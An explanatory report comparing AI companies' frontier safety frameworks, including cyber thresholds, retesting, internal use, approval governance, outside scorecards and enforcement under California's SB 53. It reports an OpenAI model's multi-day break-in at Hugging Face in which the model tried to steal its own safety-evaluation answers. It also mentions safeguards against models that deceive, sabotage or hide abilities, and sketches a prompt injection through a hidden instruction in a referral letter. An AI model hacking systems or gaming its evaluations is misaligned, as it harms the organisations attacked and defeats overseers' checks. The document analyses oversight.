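| Amazon, critical | Someone with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking | Enable that person to discover new, high-value flaws and automate the work of exploiting them | Senior leadership must approve safeguards before deployment |
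| OpenAI, High | Not specified | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not specified | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Safeguards during development |

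The word "critical" is misleading because its meaning varies by company. Google and Amazon each use it for their only cyber threshold, which is closer to "High" at Microsoft and OpenAI than to "Critical" at those two companies.

If a model helped petty criminals write ransomware that could shut down hospitals but exploited only known software flaws, Microsoft could rate the model high, because its description of that rating includes help with complex malware. Amazon's threshold requires new flaws, so the model would stay below it. At OpenAI, the result would probably depend on how much of the attack the model automated, and at Google on how much harm experts expected.

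A model that is excellent at finding unknown flaws but leaves a person to turn them into attacks would fall short of Amazon's threshold, which requires both discovery and automated exploitation. Microsoft might rate the same model high, since finding new flaws is close to one of its examples.

Amazon hasn't described its threshold consistently. Its framework refers to help for a "moderately skilled actor". At the start of their cyber tests, Krishna and colleagues instead describe the threshold as enabling a "non-expert" to find and exploit valuable flaws, which is harder for a model to reach because a non-expert needs more help. Their final verdict refers to moderately skilled attackers again, so the change of wording probably didn't affect the result, but it could matter for a model close to the threshold.

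The strongest models probably reach all four companies' thresholds. GPT-6 Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system seem to meet Amazon's threshold and Microsoft's high level as well as OpenAI's Critical level. The differences between the thresholds matter more for models slightly less capable than Astra.

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus that frameworks should cover advanced cyber threats. Anthropic belongs to the forum and adds cyber safeguards, but its policy does not require them in response to any particular test result.

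### Testing before and after safeguards

Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all promise to assess both a model's abilities and the safeguards around it, but they treat refusals differently.

Microsoft gives its low rating for weapons to a model that "does not respond" to requests about them or provides only public information. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers in some biology tests, so the same refusal can lower a model's rating at Microsoft and raise it at OpenAI. OpenAI's method may exaggerate what a model knows, but it is safer for measuring ability before adding safeguards. Microsoft partly avoids the problem of refusals hiding a model's ability by trying to bring out the model's best performance, though its framework doesn't specifically require testing a version without refusal training.

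Microsoft and OpenAI also rate models with safeguards differently. Microsoft lowers a model's rating once its safeguards work, whereas OpenAI kept Astra's Critical rating at release. OpenAI's approach is clearer for outsiders because the rating still shows what someone could do if the safeguards failed. Microsoft promises to publish a model's risk classification but doesn't say whether it means the rating before or after safeguards.

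Microsoft uses the first rating to decide how strongly to protect a model's weights. The model keeps that protection even when filters lower its rating.

### When an updated model needs another test

METR found rules on how often to test in nine of the twelve policies it compared, including the policies Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic had at the time. These rules can lead to very different results when a model improves gradually.

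Suppose a company updates a model every month, and each update raises the model's score on hacking tests by four percentage points. No single update looks important, but after five months the score has risen from 40% to 60%.

Microsoft would have to screen the model again within six months, however small the updates were, though its general benchmarks might miss an improvement limited to hacking. Google compares a new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so its reviewers should consider the whole 20-point increase. But they can still decide that it doesn't justify another full assessment.

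Amazon must retest a model before any "major updates" that could meaningfully improve its abilities. The framework doesn't specify whether staff should compare an update with the previous version or the last tested one. If they use the previous version, all five updates could go out without another test.

A rule that combined Microsoft's timetable with Google's point of comparison would be stronger than either company's rule. Anthropic comes fairly close, because its regular Risk Reports cover every model it has released, but its policy doesn't require staff to repeat a particular set of tests on each model.

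### Use inside the company

A model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access, as an unreleased OpenAI model did at Hugging Face.

OpenAI's rules cover internal use more fully than the other providers' rules because they can require safeguards before large-scale internal use or during development. Anthropic's public analyses of certain internal models help outsiders understand the risk, but they may be published after staff have started using those models.

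Google requires approval for some high-risk internal uses, but if a model reaches only the cyber level, staff can use it without the safeguards required for outside release. Google's background checks and access limits may stop a dishonest employee, but they do much less to prevent an honest employee from giving a powerful model a badly designed test.

Amazon's framework restricts only public deployment. Microsoft tests models during training and can pause development, but it doesn't specify whether "deployment" includes use by its own employees. Neither IBM nor Alibaba appears to have published a rule requiring testing for severe risks before employees use a new model.

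### Who approves and how independent they are

All twelve policies in METR's comparison include rules on accountability, but those rules don't necessarily make the approver independent. An executive who had no part in building a model may still benefit from a release, for instance because investors expect one.

China's internet regulator is the only approver outside the company. It has no stake in Qwen's sales, but it has political aims, so it can be independent of Alibaba and still not be impartial.

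Of the American companies, Microsoft has the written framework that does the most to separate the approver from the developers, by giving the decision to the executives responsible for AI governance. They can delegate it, though, and the framework doesn't specify who writes the recommendation they receive. If the developers write it, even an independent executive may see only the evidence the developers selected.

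Anthropic requires approval from both its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI has a group of safety advisers, but its chief executive makes the decision. Because Anthropic's officer can withhold approval, that officer is a stronger check than OpenAI's advisers, provided the officer can safely refuse, which Anthropic's policy doesn't guarantee.

Amazon and IBM separate the two roles less clearly, because executives who oversee model development also receive safety reports or supervise safety staff. Google gives too little information for a fair comparison. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, calls the framework's new governance section "thin" and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement.

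These differences matter most when people disagree, such as when the most senior safety reviewer objects to a launch that the head of development wants. At Anthropic, the objection stops the release if the reviewer is the Responsible Scaling Officer. At OpenAI, the chief executive can overrule the objection, and the board can reverse that decision. At Microsoft, the Executive Officers or their delegates would decide. Google and Amazon haven't published a rule for settling such a disagreement.

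None of the American companies has published a rule requiring its board to approve every frontier release. Boards may be too slow and too far from the evidence to do that well, but they could decide cases where a senior safety reviewer objects. That would give the reviewer some protection without delaying routine launches.

Employees provide another check. Microsoft lets them report concerns about its framework anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. OpenAI and Anthropic also have reporting channels. Anthropic has proposed making it explicitly illegal for a developer to lie about following its framework or to punish employees who report violations. These protections help only if employees can see enough of a review to recognise a problem.

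### When other companies' conduct changes the standard

A competitor's release can affect a review at different stages. At Microsoft, and perhaps at Amazon, it can make a model less likely to reach a threshold, even if the test results are identical. At Google, it can make the remaining risk easier to accept, but it can't change whether a model reaches a threshold. At OpenAI, it may change the safeguards, and at Anthropic, it can remove the duty to delay if the competitor is close and careless. IBM's pass mark and the Chinese standard don't depend on what competitors release.

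Microsoft's approach is the hardest for outsiders to notice. The comparison affects the rating before anyone decides which safeguards the model needs, and the framework doesn't require Microsoft to publish how much the comparison changed the rating. OpenAI must at least announce when it adjusts its requirements in response to a competitor.

### An agent that ranks hospital patients

Suppose a hospital wants an agent that reads referral letters, ranks patients by urgency and books their appointments. The company that sells the agent also built its underlying model, which is new and unreleased. In tests, the model finds some previously unknown software flaws and nearly turns them into working attacks, so it scores just below the company's cyber threshold.

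The agent could cause two different kinds of harm. It might rank patients unfairly, for example by putting them lower if their doctors write short letters. It might also attack the hospital's computers if it followed instructions that someone had hidden in a referral letter.

At Microsoft, the ranking should trigger a Sensitive Uses review because it can affect people's access to healthcare. The agent would also have to meet the core requirements for applications and any extra ones for agents. Microsoft hasn't published what fairness evidence it would require. A sensible test would use pairs of letters that describe the same symptoms but differ in length, or in the patient's age or first language.

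Microsoft would screen the model separately if it legally counted as a frontier model. If the screening found frontier capabilities, staff would assess the model fully, record their methods and doubts, and choose a rating. Executive Officers or their delegates would then decide whether to release it. In *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), Microsoft also promises some of its strictest measures for systems with "the most significant cyber capabilities", but a model just below high might not qualify.

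The agent itself would need approval too. Microsoft describes a central process for checking that teams have dealt with the risks before release, but doesn't name the person who would approve this product. It also hasn't said publicly whether that person must wait for the decision on the model.

Google would normally assess the model for critical capabilities before its first outside release. A score this close to the critical level would probably cross the alert threshold, so experts would estimate the remaining gap and prepare a response plan. If the experts confirmed that the model was below the critical level, Google wouldn't need a safety case for cyberattacks. Google doesn't track a lower level for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum would approve the model.

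A pilot at one hospital might not need the full assessment. Google allows an exception for small, private releases to particular organisations if the governance function accepts the residual risk. Google defines a small release by who receives the model, so the pilot might qualify even if a dozen hospital staff used the agent to rank 50,000 patients.

The agent would go through one or more of Google's application reviews. Google hasn't published which review would handle a healthcare product, what evidence of fair ranking the agent would need, or who would approve the launch.

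Amazon would test the model's full ability and its safeguards, and a central team would review the agent's security and safety. Because the model scored below the threshold, the testers wouldn't have to report it to senior leadership, and the framework names no other approver. The near miss would count as a pass at Amazon, while Google would at least have to examine it more closely.

Fairness is one of Amazon's eight dimensions of responsible AI, but Amazon hasn't published a minimum result for it. In its service card for Nova 2 Lite, AWS (2025) recommends that customers test a service on their own content for each use. Amazon's published rules don't specify what its own team would have to prove about the ranking.

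None of the three companies has published a rule for the risk of combining this model with this agent. Reviewers of the model would find it just short of a threshold meant for severe harm, and reviewers of the ranking might never see the model's hacking scores. But access can make the same hacking ability more dangerous. OpenAI said Astra's hacking ability depends on "the right tools and access", and an agent connected to a hospital's network may have both.

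Microsoft seems most likely to catch the problem, because it shares model findings with product teams and tested Copilot Cowork for hidden instructions. Any of the three could check for it directly by putting hidden instructions in a mock referral letter and watching whether the agent starts probing a copy of the hospital's network.

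## What outside assessments show about whether companies follow their rules

Three recent assessments score AI companies on their rules or on what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by university researchers, gives 13 companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they publish about their main model. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies from A+ to F. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, scores the text of 12 companies' frontier safety frameworks.

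| Company | Transparency Index, out of 100 | AI Safety Index | Framework score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35 | C | 33% |
| Google | 41 | C | 20% |
| Microsoft | Declined to take part | Not included | 18% |
| Amazon | 39 | Not included | 18% |
| IBM | 95 | Not included | Not included |
| Alibaba | 26 | D- | Not included |

All three groups worked mainly from public documents. They can tell whether a company has made a promise or published a test result, but they usually can't tell whether staff kept the promise or ran the test well.

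### What companies disclose about their tests

For the Transparency Index, companies chose a flagship model as of May 2025. Amazon, Google, IBM and OpenAI submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled reports for Anthropic and Alibaba from public sources, partly with an AI agent. Two people scored each item separately, and companies could then challenge the results. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average, partly because they could add information that wasn't already public, which put Anthropic and Alibaba at a disadvantage.

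The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. The researchers replaced more than half the indicators and made others stricter, so companies did not necessarily become that much more secretive. But some did withdraw information. In 2024, OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but in 2025 it did not.

Most of the 100 indicators have little to do with deciding whether to release a model. For example, 34 cover topics such as training data, computing power and water use, while only one is about whether the company has a body that reviews the model before deployment.

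Five indicators on risk testing cover the risks a company considered, the results it published at launch, whether outsiders could repeat the tests, and who outside the company carried out tests. IBM earned all five points, Anthropic and OpenAI three each, Amazon two, Google one and Alibaba none.

Among the companies covered here, only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the point for testing risks before release and publishing the results at launch. Google probably missed it because the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card came out about three weeks late. Amazon published an unusually detailed evaluation of Nova Premier, but presumably too late to count. Late publication is a failing when customers are already using a model, but it doesn't mean the company skipped the tests.

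### How firm the written promises are

Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify risks, decide how much risk is acceptable, reduce it, and assign responsibility for decisions. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, drawn from older industries that have had decades to develop their rules. But a company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51%, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another.

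The companies differed most in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 24%, Amazon 22% and Google 11%. Only Anthropic described a role similar to an executive risk officer. Microsoft's weakest area was identifying risks, where it scored 7%.

The scores are somewhat out of date because Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have since revised their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the stopping rule. The current version might lose points for dropping that rule and gain some for its Risk Reports and outside reviews.

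The AI Safety Index covers newer documents and raises similar concerns. Its reviewers criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and Google for not making clear who can stop a deployment independently of its executives. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement.

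The agreement between the two assessments is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for this part of its index and drew on evidence SaferAI had collected, although the institute's own reviewers chose the grades. Google's low marks are good evidence that it publishes little about who makes decisions, but much weaker evidence about how carefully those people decide.

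The assessments can also rank companies differently because they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta one percentage point higher than Google DeepMind, while the AI Safety Index gave Meta a D+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta's framework made more specific commitments in some areas, but the AI Safety Index also gives credit for testing and research.

### What the AI Safety Index adds about practice

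The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until June 3, 2026, and sent companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered it, but Alibaba Cloud did not. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, using 37 indicators in six areas. They could decide how much weight to give each indicator within an area, so two experts could reasonably give different grades based on the same evidence.

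Small differences in the overall grade mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 it needed for a C+. The overall grade also covers subjects that have little to do with pre-release review, such as military work. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that reviews its models very carefully could still do badly on that indicator because it disagrees with the policy.

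The grades for risk assessment are more relevant. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, and Alibaba Cloud received an F. The reviewers found that no company had run an uplift study on the flagship model under review, and that almost none had an independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay outside testers, which could make testers less willing to criticise a client.

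These findings cover only the nine companies in the AI Safety Index. Amazon, which isn't one of them, reported a study of Nova 2.0 Lite with nearly 800 participants. A reader who relied on the index alone could wrongly conclude that nobody in the industry was doing such studies.

OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use" by employees. This disclosure is more informative than a grade because it describes what the company did, but it doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rules, which make outside testing optional.

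The reviewers also compared companies' whistleblower policies with their records. They judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba had not followed their policies, citing complaints or allegations of retaliation. Many of these cases are disputed, and some are unrelated to AI safety. They still matter for pre-release review because employees are often the only people who can see that a company has ignored its procedure.

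### IBM's high score and OpenAI's low one

IBM has the highest score in the history of the Transparency Index but has not published a framework for severe risks. It earned full marks for information about its data, computing power and risk tests. It also earned the point for disclosing risk thresholds, presumably because it publishes Granite's pass mark on the AttaQ questions.

That pass mark covers harmful answers but not dangerous abilities. IBM advertises its top ranking on the page where it describes Granite as trustworthy. The ranking is good evidence that IBM has been open about how it built the model, but not that IBM tested it for severe risks.

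OpenAI's results are nearly the reverse. It scored 35 on the Transparency Index, earning none of the nine points for computing power and only one of the 12 for how it acquired data. Yet its frontier framework came second in the SaferAI study, and it later published detailed hacking tests for GPT-6 Astra. IBM's disclosures would therefore be more useful to a publisher worried about copyright, and OpenAI's to a bank worried about cyberattacks.

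Neither kind of disclosure shows whether a review was good. Two companies could earn the same point for naming the outside firm that tested a model before release, even if one firm had three days, as Apollo Research did with Astra, and the other had three months. A framework could also score well for having a clear threshold even if the company set it too high to catch a dangerous model. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this, and the Future of Life Institute says it has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

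It is also hard to tell whether a company is keeping a promise when it publishes nothing about it. The Transparency Index cites an earlier study by Wang and colleagues of the promises 16 companies made to the Biden administration. By the end of 2024, 11 of those companies had published nothing about how they were keeping their promise to protect model weights. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, some because the researchers had asked. The two groups of companies differ, but some companies in the earlier study were probably protecting their weights without publishing how.

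### What companies say about the scoring

The Transparency Index researchers contacted 23 companies, and only seven submitted reports. Microsoft was among those that declined. The index lists some of the reasons for declining but doesn't attribute them to specific companies. One company said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another said it was too busy, and a third said such transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells mainly to businesses. The last objection is hard to accept, since the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

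Companies that took part objected to specific questions. Google withheld information on 30 of the 100 indicators. It argued that figures for computing power, combined with details of a model's design and data, could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. It also warned that details about training data could help someone poison that data. Amazon said it didn't publicly disclose information on 33 indicators, and Anthropic described information on 27 as proprietary.

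Google has a reasonable case for withholding details about computing power and training data. Few customers need the exact number of operations to decide whether a model is safe, and a competitor might learn something valuable from it. Google has a much weaker case for withholding the names of outside testers, which it also didn't disclose for the index. It later named three testing firms in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, so secrecy was apparently not essential.

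In Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, Amazon received no points for one indicator because it named the types of chip it used to train its Nova models but not how many. All-or-nothing scoring makes the results easier to compare, but a company that gives a partial answer gets the same score as one that gives none.

### Complaints and enforcement

A news search on December 6, 2026, found no enforcement action under California's SB 53. The search did not cover the EU AI Act. No company can yet face enforcement for breaching its duties under New York's RAISE Act, because those duties don't begin until January 2027.

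The most relevant public accusation under SB 53 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by not following its own Preparedness Framework. The group said the High rating required safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place before release.

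OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were needed only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work autonomously for long periods. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. It isn't clear whether the Midas Project filed a formal complaint, and no ruling appears to be public.

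OpenAI may have always intended the narrower reading. But it published the clarification alongside a model that the broader reading might have stopped, which is a poor time to settle what a safety rule means. The Preparedness Framework appears unchanged since then, so the same dispute could happen again.

A regulator would have to decide which reading was right before deciding whether OpenAI had complied. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a framework under SB 53. A similar complaint today might also have to rely on OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company now designates as the framework the law requires.

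An OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face shows a gap in what the law covers. Several state attorneys general wrote to the company about the incident in August 2026. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), describes a multi-day attack in which the model tried to steal the answers to its own safety evaluation. The letter is not a lawsuit or a finding that OpenAI broke the law.

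Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers that a mistake. The incident was serious for Hugging Face, but it apparently fell far short of the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

States can also use older laws. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI under consumer-protection and common law, and wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for alleged harm to people in the state. That case doesn't depend on whether OpenAI followed its frontier framework.

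GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a law under which government bodies trust companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, but verify what the companies say. Companies have now published a good deal of that evidence. A public check by the state, using the records of an actual release, would answer questions that none of the three scoring projects can.
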